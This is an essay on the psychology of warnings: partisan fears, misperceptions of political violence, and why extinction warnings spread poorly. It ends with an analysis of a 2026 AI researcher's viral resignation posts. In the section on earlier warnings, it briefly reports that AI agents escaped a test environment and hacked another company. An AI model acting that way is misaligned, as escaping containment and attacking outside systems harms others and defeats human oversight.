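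Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised this objection in 2020 to many experiments on politically motivated reasoning. The objection doesn't explain why Ann and Bob disagreed in the first place, and loyalty may well be part of the reason. Either way, people doubt a warning more if they didn't already believe it, and the warner's credentials may not overcome that doubt.

### Are conservatives readier to believe in hazards?

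Cultural theory implies that each side fears different things. Some psychologists argue that conservatives are more alert to danger in general. In research from before the 2016 American election, Fessler and colleagues found that more conservative Americans had a larger bias toward believing in hazards over benefits. The political scientist Joseph Uscinski offered another explanation, that people out of power see more threats. A Democrat was president at the time of the research, and Uscinski advised caution until someone repeated the result after a Republican victory.

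Samore, Fessler and colleagues (2018), in *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not*, did so in April and December 2017, when Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. They asked two samples of Americans, of 449 and 436 people, to rate how true 16 mostly nonpolitical statements were. Some described hazards, such as kale absorbing a toxic metal from the soil, and others described benefits, such as carrots greatly improving eyesight. More conservative participants again showed a larger bias toward believing the hazards. For each standard deviation of conservatism, the bias was 0.23 standard deviations larger in the first sample and 0.22 in the second, compared with 0.12 to 0.19 before the election.

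If being out of power had caused the earlier result, that result should have shrunk or reversed after the election. It did neither, so Uscinski's explanation looks weak, at least for this kind of belief. But the effect is small, since political orientation and demographic factors together explained only about 4% of the variation between people. Samore and colleagues also warn that the samples before and after the election differed, and that some conservatives may have thought a hidden "deep state" was still in charge.

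Evidence for the broader claim that conservatives react more strongly to threats is mixed. In 2020, Bert Bakker and colleagues repeated a famous small experiment in which conservatives had shown stronger bodily reactions to threatening images, and did not find the difference. A general readiness to believe in hazards also doesn't predict who will fear a particular one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American liberals worried more about the virus than conservatives did, which fits better with the theory that groups select which dangers to fear than with the theory that one side is more fearful in general.

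People who tend to believe warnings about kale won't necessarily tend to spread fears about political opponents. *Tribalism Is Human Nature*, which argues that evolution has made people on all sides loyal to their groups, cites a meta-analysis in which liberals and conservatives showed similar levels of partisan bias. Words about the out-group also had a similar effect on sharing for both.

### What each party believes about the other's violence

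Democrats and Republicans in the United States both fear that the other side approves of political violence. In Mernyk, Pink and colleagues' (2022) *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, members of each party reported their own support for violence against the other party and their willingness to take part in it, then guessed how the average member of the other party had answered. Their guesses were 245% to 442% too high, and both parties were off by about the same amount. If the true average had been 10 on a 100-point scale, the guesses would have been between about 35 and 54.

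Other surveys find the same kind of error, but its size varies. In one sample of 408 people from *Democrats overestimate Republicans' support for political violence more than vice versa*, Democrats guessed that about 30% of Republicans supported political violence, when fewer than 2% said they did. Republicans guessed 19% for Democrats, when the true figure was under 4%. The Bulwark's *Is the Other Party "the Enemy"?* reports a survey taken after the 2024 attempt on Trump's life. Democrats in that survey guessed that 47% of Republicans would agree that violence against Democrats was now justified, when 13% did.

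The true level of support for political violence is uncertain because survey results depend heavily on the question. More in Common's *From Our Archives* points to vague wording and to people who click through a survey without reading, which by one estimate can inflate the figures by more than 40%. It also cites a 2022 study that put real support at no more than about 7%. At the higher end, *Mind the Gap* (2026) found in an experiment that about 19% of participants justified political violence, and more did so when the target belonged to the other party. Even that figure is well below many of the guesses. The fear has some basis, since a few percent of American adults is millions of people and a single person can shoot a candidate, but people overestimate how common such views are.

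The error may also be dangerous, since people who think their opponents are ready for violence may feel justified in preparing for it themselves. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* (2026) describes a vicious circle in which exaggerated beliefs about opponents make them seem callous and violent, and this perception is associated with more hostility toward them. To test whether correcting the error would help, Mernyk and colleagues showed some participants their own guess beside the true figure. Support for violence was 34% lower than among participants who saw no correction, and in a separate experiment willingness to engage in it was 44% lower. The effect was largest among those who had been most wrong, and the effect on willingness was still present about a month later. The correction didn't make people like the other party more.

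Later results are less encouraging. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, reported that corrections had no effect when participants also received competing information, which is nearly always present outside a laboratory. Druckman had worked on the 2022 study, so he was not a hostile critic. Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective*, ran experiments with 2,846 people and found no consistent effect on support for partisan violence. But they corrected beliefs about opponents' demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices, not beliefs about violence, so this was not the same test.

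Dislike of the other party is hard to reduce by any method. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined results from 77 attempts and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks. Even a correction that works has to compete with dozens of new stories the next day.

### Why tribal fears reach a ceiling

A fear about one party appeals mainly to people who already oppose it, which limits how far it can spread. Suppose 40% of a town supports the party of the county clerk's opponents, and only they share a story about the clerk. Each person who shares it produces 1.6 new sharers on average. Anyone in town might share a warning about the dam, but each person who does produces only 1.2. Even so, if each story starts with one sharer, the clerk story gains about 110 new sharers at the tenth step and the dam warning about 6.

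Both stories slow down as they run out of new people. If each share reaches random members of the potential audience, a standard formula from the study of epidemics gives the fraction *z* of that audience who eventually see a story that takes off:

z = 1 − e^(−R × z)

For the clerk story, with R = 1.6, this is about 64% of the party's supporters, or 26% of the town. For the dam warning, with R = 1.2, it is about 31% of the whole town, so the slower warning eventually reaches more people. In practice, people may lose interest in the warning, or another story may displace it, before it spreads that far.

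The story about the clerk stops spreading outside the party partly because the same accusation is weaker evidence to outsiders. Suppose everyone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the clerk cheated. The party's supporters trust its activists, and think they would make the accusation 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The accusation therefore raises their estimate to 40%. The clerk's supporters accept the 60% figure but think the activists would make the accusation 50% of the time if it were false, so their estimate rises only to about 12%.

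Information escapes real clusters of like-minded people more than it does in this example. Cheng and Jin (2025), in *Echo Chambers and Homophily in the Diffusion of Risk Information*, studied warnings on Weibo about genetically modified food, an issue that divides people into camps but is not a contest between parties. They started with 388,722 reposts of 2,444 messages and estimated users' attitudes from what those users had written. In the final network of about 56,000 users, the odds that one user would repost another were 87% lower if the two held completely opposite views than if they agreed. The preference for like-minded sources was about two and a half times as strong among opponents of the technology as among everyone else.

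Even so, about 20% of the reposting links ran between opponents and non-opponents. After the model accounted for similarity of attitude and other network features, these links were 1.78 times as common as expected by chance. Some may have been hostile, since people also repost claims to attack them. The attitude scores came from posts made within four days of a repost, so reposting a warning may have helped classify a user as an opponent. That would make the camps look more separate than they were.

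How much the ceiling matters depends on the warning's purpose. A party that only wants its own supporters to vote can succeed with a story that nobody else believes. Supporters of repairing the dam may need votes from both parties, and would lose some if people came to see the cracks as one party's issue.

A fear may spread further across political lines when the messenger seems to share the audience's values. In an experiment that Kahan and colleagues published in 2010, about 1,500 Americans read arguments for and against vaccinating schoolgirls against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. The arguments came from fictional experts whose appearance and book titles hinted at their values. When each expert took the side that people with those values usually take, participants divided more sharply along cultural lines. When the experts swapped sides, so that participants heard the unfamiliar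 argument from someone who seemed to share their values, the division shrank.

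## Why do warnings of extinction often spread poorly?

Many extinction warnings get little attention, and disbelief explains less of this than one might expect. Judged by potential audience alone, they should spread further than any other kind of warning, because they concern everyone, while a tribal fear appeals mainly to one camp.

Many people accept warnings of extinction, but the risk still has low salience for them. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, close to the 6% median in a survey of 80 experts. About 92% of the Americans thought people could do something to reduce the risk, and 63% agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. But when another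 American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) was an early attempt to explain this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned about superintelligence for decades, applied standard findings about errors of judgment to global disasters. There were then no experiments on how people think about extinction in particular, but researchers have since run some and repeated several of the older studies. Yudkowsky also observed that people who would never hurt a child sometimes say that humanity may not deserve to survive. Such people are rare. In Coleman and colleagues' American samples, about 7% said extinction in the next century would be good, while about a quarter called it neither good nor bad.

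### Why a million times more deaths isn't a million times more frightening

People's concern rises much more slowly than the number of victims. Yudkowsky's main example of this "scope neglect" is a 1993 study in which participants said how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

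That study is weaker than its fame suggests. Exxon funded it while facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and had an interest in showing that surveys can't put a price on nature. Participants also read that even the largest number of birds in the survey was about 2% of the population. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys and found that in most of them, people offered to pay more for larger benefits.

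People rarely offer proportionally more money to reduce a larger risk or save more lives. Yudkowsky cites a study of chlorinated drinking water in which a 600-fold increase in the risk of death raised what people would pay only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people in Britain to imagine they were ministers with up to £100,000 to spend on each of several flood-protection projects. The participants allotted an average of £13,175 to save one British life, about £14,900 to save five and about £23,000 to save 32.

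If concern grew with the logarithm of the number of deaths, as Yudkowsky suggests, each tenfold increase in deaths would add the same amount of concern. A disaster that killed 1,000 people would score 3, and one that killed all 8 billion would score 9.9. Extinction would arouse about three times as much concern as the smaller disaster, although it would kill eight million times as many people.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others make a stronger claim, called psychic numbing: past some point, more deaths can make people care *less*. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler found some support for it in brain scans of the same 25 people, whose responses to headlines about British lives at risk weakened as the numbers grew. In *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 mentions of deaths in news articles and Reddit posts. As the number of dead rose,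 the language became less negative and less intense, and expressed less fear and anger. That could make a warning spread less, since angry or anxious content tends to be shared more. But writers may use drier words for the total deaths in a war than for deaths in a house fire, and the study couldn't measure what readers felt.

A related finding has only partly survived replication. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, reported that people valued saving a fixed number of lives more when fewer people were at risk overall. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the original studies with 4,799 participants. The result of one study held up in both attempts, but three attempts at the other found the opposite. There is good evidence that people respond too little to scale, but much weaker evidence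 that they care less as disasters get larger.

Making people think harder about scale may not help much either. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. Some participants first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million. Doing so lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no clear effect on how participants ranked extinction against healthcare and other issues. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Their priorities didn't change, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among those without the training.

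### Does a warning need a single victim?

In September 2015, Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy, drowned while his family was trying to reach Greece, and a photograph of his body appeared around the world. Daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold, according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, although hundreds of thousands of people had already died in the war. Campaigners often conclude that a warning needs a single identifiable victim.

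Experiments support this less than they once seemed to. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results and found a very weak average effect on helping (a correlation of 0.05). FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists a failed replication of one of the best-known experiments, with an estimated effect of zero. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found that appeals about one person drew no more donations, policy support or offers to volunteer than appeals about many. The Kurdi photograph may have worked because it was shocking and many newspapers printed it at once.

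Stories about an identifiable victim may spread even if they have little effect on donations, because the emotions they stir might make people share them. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), pictures and descriptions of a child strengthened people's reported emotions without making them willing to give more.

Extinction warnings may also spread poorly because nobody has been harmed yet. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested a very mild way of identifying victims. People gave more to a charity when it had already chosen which family would benefit than when it was about to choose one from the same list, even though they learned nothing about the family in either case. The failed replications used names and photographs, so they don't test this finding directly. A warning about a future pandemic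 has the same disadvantage, because its victims haven't been determined yet. An extinction warning is a little different, because if everyone will die, the victims include the reader and the reader's children.

### Is losing everyone much worse than losing almost everyone?

People who work to prevent extinction often think it would be far worse than any disaster with survivors, because it would also end humanity's future. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this argument by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the bigger one was between the two wars.

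Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst:

- A: no catastrophe
- B: a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
- C: a catastrophe that immediately kills 100% of it

Those who put A first and C last then said which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between A and B or the one between B and C. Only 23% in a British sample and 19% in an American one chose the difference between B and C, which meant that they found extinction uniquely bad.

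Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. In a third, participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from B and go on to a long future but could not recover from C. The last version described that future as very long and better than today "in every conceivable way".

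| Version | Britain: found extinction uniquely bad | United States: found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survival would lead to a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the American one for sterility. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and give little thought to what comes later.

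The majority answer isn't a mistake if only deaths count. With 8 billion people alive, B kills 6.4 billion and C kills only 1.6 billion more. But if people who would otherwise be born also count, the future can outweigh both figures. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, the next 10,000 years would add 1.3 trillion people, over 150 times as many as are now alive. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to create those people is a loss. Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

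Participants may also have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted. Even so, about half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans who saw it held the majority view. Schubert and colleagues also recruited people committed to preventing existential risk. Of the 28 who saw the version without a reminder and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The people most likely to write extinction warnings therefore judge extinction very differently from their readers. They may expect "everyone will die" to sound far worse than "most people will die", but to many readers it sounds only slightly worse.

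### Nothing like it has happened before

The availability heuristic can also make people underrate a danger if they can't remember an example of it. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where residents tended to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. He argues that people may likewise underestimate the chance of human extinction because it has never happened.

In an experiment by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004), participants chose between a certain gain of 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points. When they read the odds, 36% chose the gamble. When they learned about it only by trying both options repeatedly, 88% chose it, partly because many had rarely seen it give no points. The same thing happens with rare disasters. If a dam has a 1% chance of failing each year, there is about a 60% chance that it will last 50 years, so most people who live below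 such a dam for that long will never see it fail.

But people don't seem to treat extinction as impossible. A median estimate of 5% this century isn't low, though such answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. In an older survey that Coleman and colleagues cite, only about 3% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. The lack of a precedent may mainly keep people from thinking about the danger, and have less effect on the probability they give when asked.

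### Fast growth and distant dates

Some dangers grow slowly at first and then very quickly. Suppose a new virus infects 100 people and the number of cases doubles every three days. After three days there are 200 cases. Someone who expects another 100 every three days will predict 600 cases by day 15, but there will be 3,200. They will predict 1,100 by day 30, but there will be more than 100,000.

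Lammers, Crusius and Gast found in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) that Americans underestimated exponential growth early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants who were helped to work through the growth step by step made smaller errors and supported social distancing more. Knowing about the bias isn't enough to avoid it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), most participants expected other people to underestimate the growth in cases, but then underestimated it themselves. They did better when the researchers gave them the doubling time instead of the daily growth rate.

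*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same error makes warnings about AI seem unrealistic, because many of them describe AI that speeds up its own development. This is plausible, but the virus experiments don't test it. Someone who doubts that AI progress will keep accelerating may understand the arithmetic and disagree with the forecast. The error also doesn't explain why people ignore asteroids or nuclear war, since those risks don't build up in this way.

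An experiment suggests that indifference to the distant future, another common explanation, is not the main obstacle. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Oliver Hauser and colleagues had small groups take money from a shared pool. If a group took too much, the next group got nothing. Individuals deciding for themselves almost always exhausted the pool, mostly because a minority took far more than their share, but the pool lasted when each group voted on how much to take. Most participants were willing to give up some money for strangers in later groups. In the climate experiment described at the start, making the danger feel close raised belief only slightly.

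Many extinction warnings are about the near future. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 18% of Americans said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years.

### No villain, and nobody else reacting

Yudkowsky begins his chapter by suggesting that anyone who destroys the world will probably do so by mistake. People have less reason to be angry about a mistake, and anger helps political accusations spread. Harm may also seem smaller when it is accidental. In experiments Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske published in 2013, participants read about a chief executive whose bad investment had cost employees money. The losses were the same in every version, but participants judged the harm greater when the executive had caused it on purpose.

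When nobody is obviously responsible, people may also look to one another to see whether the danger is real. Yudkowsky describes a 1960s experiment in which smoke entered a room. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored it. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues confirmed this "bystander effect" but found it weaker in clearly dangerous emergencies. In 2019, Richard Philpot and colleagues found from security-camera footage that somebody stepped in during about nine in ten public fights. An extinction warning is more like the smoke than a fight, because it is hard to tell whether there is an emergency. If most people carry on as normal, each may take the others' calm as reassurance.

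### Doomsday warnings that did spread

Some predictions of total destruction have spread widely. In the 1840s, William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, persuaded tens of thousands of Americans that Christ was about to return and the world would burn. His followers spread the message through lectures, tent meetings and their own newspapers, and eventually settled on October 22, 1844 as the date. A rumor that the Maya calendar predicted the end of the world in December 2012 also spread globally. That year, about one in ten people surveyed by the polling company Ipsos across 21 countries believed it.

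These prophecies had no precedent either, but Miller's had several things that a warning about an asteroid lacks: a date, a call to repent, a promise of salvation for those who did, and a community of fellow believers. Believers who passed on his warning were therefore also passing on good news. Coleman and colleagues point out that many religious prophecies describe a terrible but temporary upheaval, not the permanent end of humanity.

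Fear of nuclear war spread without any promise of salvation. In June 1982, up to a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. The film reached this audience without a villain. It followed a few ordinary families and left it unclear which side had fired first. But ABC had promoted the national broadcast for months, so the size of the audience doesn't show that people would have passed the story on by themselves.

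The film changed opinions less than its supporters hoped or its critics feared. Polls soon afterward found little change in views on defense policy, and the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who surveyed people before and after the broadcast, found mostly modest effects. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak argued that the early pollsters had asked the wrong questions. They found that viewers became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war and more inclined to take part in antinuclear activities. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the film as a success in mobilizing the public, but these surveys support only a modest effect. Many viewers were already worried about nuclear war, so the film had less room to change their minds.

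Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear war was easier to imagine than an AI takeover because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The film *The Day After* showed survivors, so strictly speaking it was a warning of catastrophe, not extinction.

The idea of nuclear winter came closer to a warning of extinction. Three weeks before the film, the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze much of the world. The idea became famous, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said it had influenced Soviet policy. But it did not stay prominent. Later models predicted milder cooling, and the Cold War ended. In a 2023 survey by Paul Ingram of the University of Cambridge, fewer than one in ten Americans or Britons said they had heard about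 nuclear winter from recent media or culture.

### The dangers people already know

Nuclear war remains one of the most widely feared causes of extinction. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about nine possible causes. The table shows how many were at least somewhat concerned that each would end the human race.

| Possible cause | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
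| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

The top four were all dangers that people had lived through or heard about in the news for years. YouGov didn't measure familiarity, and people may have been more concerned about the more likely threats. That could explain why aliens ranked low, but it explains less well why people were more concerned about nuclear weapons, which they had known about for longer, than about AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and forecasters with strong track records both thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100.

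Seeing a threat in fiction doesn't seem to be enough to make people worry about it, since almost everyone has seen an alien invasion on a screen. Experience with a technology may matter more. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so frequent users weren't just more anxious in general. Age could explain part of the gap, because younger people were also much more concerned about AI.

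Naming a cause may help too. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, 43% were concerned about human extinction, fewer than were later concerned about nuclear weapons alone. This makes little logical sense, since extinction by nuclear weapons is one kind of extinction. Yudkowsky describes a similar error, confirmed by many experiments, in which added detail makes a story seem more likely. But the order of the questions may also have contributed, because people had been thinking about extinction for longer when they reached the specific causes.

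### How tribal fears and extinction warnings differ

The table compares typical examples. Some warnings don't fit, such as a claim that the other party will start a nuclear war.

| | Tribal fear | Extinction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit | A rival group or its leaders | Often nobody, or many people who each contribute a little |
| Victim | The sharer's own side, often with a named example | Everyone, but nobody yet |
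| Precedent | Plenty, with new examples every day | None for humans, only smaller disasters |
| Evidence | Incidents, quotations and videos | Arguments, models and expert estimates |
| Emotion | Anger and contempt as well as fear | Fear, sadness or disbelief |
| Available action | Voting, donating, protesting | Mostly decisions by governments and companies |
| Social reward for sharing | Shows loyalty to friends | Uncertain, and may make the sharer seem odd |
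| Potential audience | Mainly one camp | Everyone, unless one camp adopts the issue |

The lack of a precedent is inherent in the risk. There has been no earlier human extinction to record, so the evidence has to come from arguments, models and smaller disasters. Limits on what one person can do are also mostly inherent in the risk, because reducing it can take measures such as treaties, which a household can't negotiate. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' study rated governments' ability to reduce the danger at 5.8 out of 7 and a typical citizen's at 3.0.

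Other differences depend on how people tell the story. A writer can describe one family or give a death toll, state a doubling time or a growth rate, and mention the long-term future or leave it out. A writer can also say what governments should do and how readers could press them to do it.

Whether a warning of extinction has a culprit depends on both the risk and how the writer presents it. An asteroid has no culprit, however the story is told. Nuclear weapons and AI involve people who make decisions, so a writer can choose whether to focus on them.

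The social reward for warning about extinction depends mostly on the audience. The first person in a group of friends to do it may seem strange, but Miller's followers in 1844 would have expected one another to warn that the world was ending.

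## Why did one AI researcher's resignation draw over 100 million views?

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. In the first, he wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, that "neither company is acting responsibly", and that they were "gambling with our lives". In the third, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The first post had over 100 million views within a day, although extinction warnings often get little attention and Coxon's account had fewer than 100 followers.

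Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code before its developers refine its behavior. A former colleague quoted in *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) called him a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did.

### What 169 million views means

Published view counts differ mainly because people checked at different times. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reported 104 million on September 9, within 20 hours of the post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million the same day, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported over 115 million by that evening. The count had passed 150 million when Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, checked it on the afternoon of September 10. Geudens (2026), in *What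 will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*, reported that it had passed 167 million by September 12. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, recorded 169 million on September 13, and the count was the same two days later. About 60% of those 169 million views therefore came in the first 20 hours.

A view count doesn't show how many people saw a post, because someone who scrolls past it on a phone and later sees it on a laptop can add two views. Yet the Associated Press reported, in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. If viewers averaged three views each, 169 million views would mean about 56 million people. But the count also leaves out people who heard about the posts on television or from friends.

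The first post also drew most of the views. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published on September 10, gives the third post 24.1 million views, about a sixth as many as the first had that day. Many more people saw the first post's accusation against two companies than saw Coxon's own statement, in the third, that AI could kill everyone.

### Earlier warnings

People inside the industry had been giving similar warnings for years. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's resignation with several of them. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the risks. In May 2024, Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools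 for slowing AI development. OpenAI had just disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

Joe Benton's resignation is a closer comparison. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and warned on X that humanity might not survive the race to build machines smarter than people. He wrote about it at length only after Coxon's posts, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). The New Indian Express called him the "second" insider in its headline, *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026), although he had resigned first.

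| Warning | Seniority | Wording | Named culprit | Corroboration | Timing | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | Pioneer of the field | Human-level AI may be much closer than he had thought | None | Heads of leading AI companies signed a statement on extinction risk that month | Five months after ChatGPT's launch | Worldwide news, no comparable count |
| Leike, May 2024 | Co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | OpenAI | Little from current staff | Data centers barely a public issue | 6.1 million views |
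| Sharma, February 2026 | Led Anthropic's safeguards research | "The world is in peril" | None | Little from current staff | Opinion on data centers starting to turn | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Over 1,100 employees, some very senior | Asked for tools for "deliberately pacing" AI | None | The signers backed one another | After the first news of escaped agents | No count reported |
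| Benton, August 2026 | Managed an Anthropic safety team | Humanity may not survive | AI companies in general | Unclear | As fuller reports on the agents appeared | No count reported |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Ordinary researcher | "Gambling with our lives" | OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic's alignment science lead, 83 minutes later | Shortly after those reports | 169 million views |

The number of signers had grown to more than 1,300 by September, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

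Seniority cannot explain these differences, since nearly everyone else in the table was more senior than Coxon. Coxon's first post had about 169 times as many views as Sharma's, but only about 33 times as many reposts (164,000 against 5,000). Another warning about AI had already come close to Coxon's view count. In February 2026, the same month as Sharma's resignation, Matt Shumer, the chief executive of a small AI company, posted that AI would soon disrupt white-collar jobs. That post passed 75 million views, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers debate AI's impact on white-collar jobs as disruption fears grow*.

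### Plainer and angrier wording

Coxon used ordinary words to accuse two named companies of risking the reader's life. Leike also blamed a company, but for neglecting its "safety culture and processes", which sounds more like a workplace problem. Sharma wrote of several connected crises, not only AI, and the staff letter asked for a policy without blaming anyone. A culprit and a personal threat should both make people angrier and therefore more willing to share.

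If the wording made the post spread, the post should have been spreading unusually fast before anyone important confirmed it. Equally blunt accusations from other little-known researchers should also have drawn many views. The accusation drew more views than the extinction claim, but this is only weak evidence for the explanation, because the first post in a thread usually gets the most views whatever it contains.

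To explain the difference in reach, wording would also have needed a much larger effect here than in the studies described earlier, which found that each moral-emotional word was associated with about 13% more sharing on average. At that rate, Coxon would have needed about 27 more such words than Leike to get 28 times the reach, but his whole first post had 39 words.

Viewers didn't repost Coxon's post at an unusually high rate either. It got about one repost per 1,000 views, compared with about five for Sharma's. At that rate, each repost had to bring in about 1,000 new views for the post to keep spreading, which probably required X's algorithm to recommend it widely. This suggests that Coxon's advantage came largely from how many people X showed the post to. The difference in repost rates doesn't show that Sharma's wording was better, because a post that stays among people interested in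 AI should get more reposts per view than one shown to everybody.

### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. He wrote that "Jacob is correct", that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

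Paddo argues that the post spread because of Hubinger's support, since colleagues had mostly met earlier resignations with silence. Axios similarly reported that his support made the warning "vastly more explosive". Like the engineer in the reservoir example, Hubinger was credible because he still worked for the company, which was weeks away from going public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion.

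However, confirmation that came after the post took off can explain only its later growth. AI safety campaigners were sharing the post within minutes, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had encouraged Coxon to resign. If confirmation mattered most, views should have risen much faster after Hubinger's reply than in the 83 minutes before it, but the earliest published counts come from much later that day, too late to show whether they did. By the time Anna Wang, another Anthropic employee, agreed publicly, 16 hours had passed and the post was already famous. Some colleagues may have spoken up *because* it was spreading.

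Hubinger's reply had about 40 million views by September 10, but it quoted Coxon's third post, which had 24.1 million. So most people who saw the first post probably didn't reach it directly from the reply. The reply could still have helped the first post spread by persuading journalists that the story was important.

The earlier cases also show that confirmation isn't enough to make a warning spread this widely. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the July letter had more than 1,000 signatures. But neither was a reply to a colleague who had just resigned in protest, and confirmation may matter more when it settles whether an accuser is telling the truth.

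### Data centers and escaped agents

Another explanation, which Lichtenberg emphasizes, is the audience's anger about data centers, large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Few people had an opinion about data centers when Hinton and Leike resigned. In February and March 2026, polls by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup moved from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centers quickly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed a data center in their own area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic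 governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict building.

People who already resent AI companies, for example over higher power bills, may be more willing to share an accusation against them, even if they don't believe that AI will kill everyone. If so, warnings about AI should generally have spread further after the spring of 2026 than before it, and Coxon's should have spread most widely in places with a dispute over a data center.

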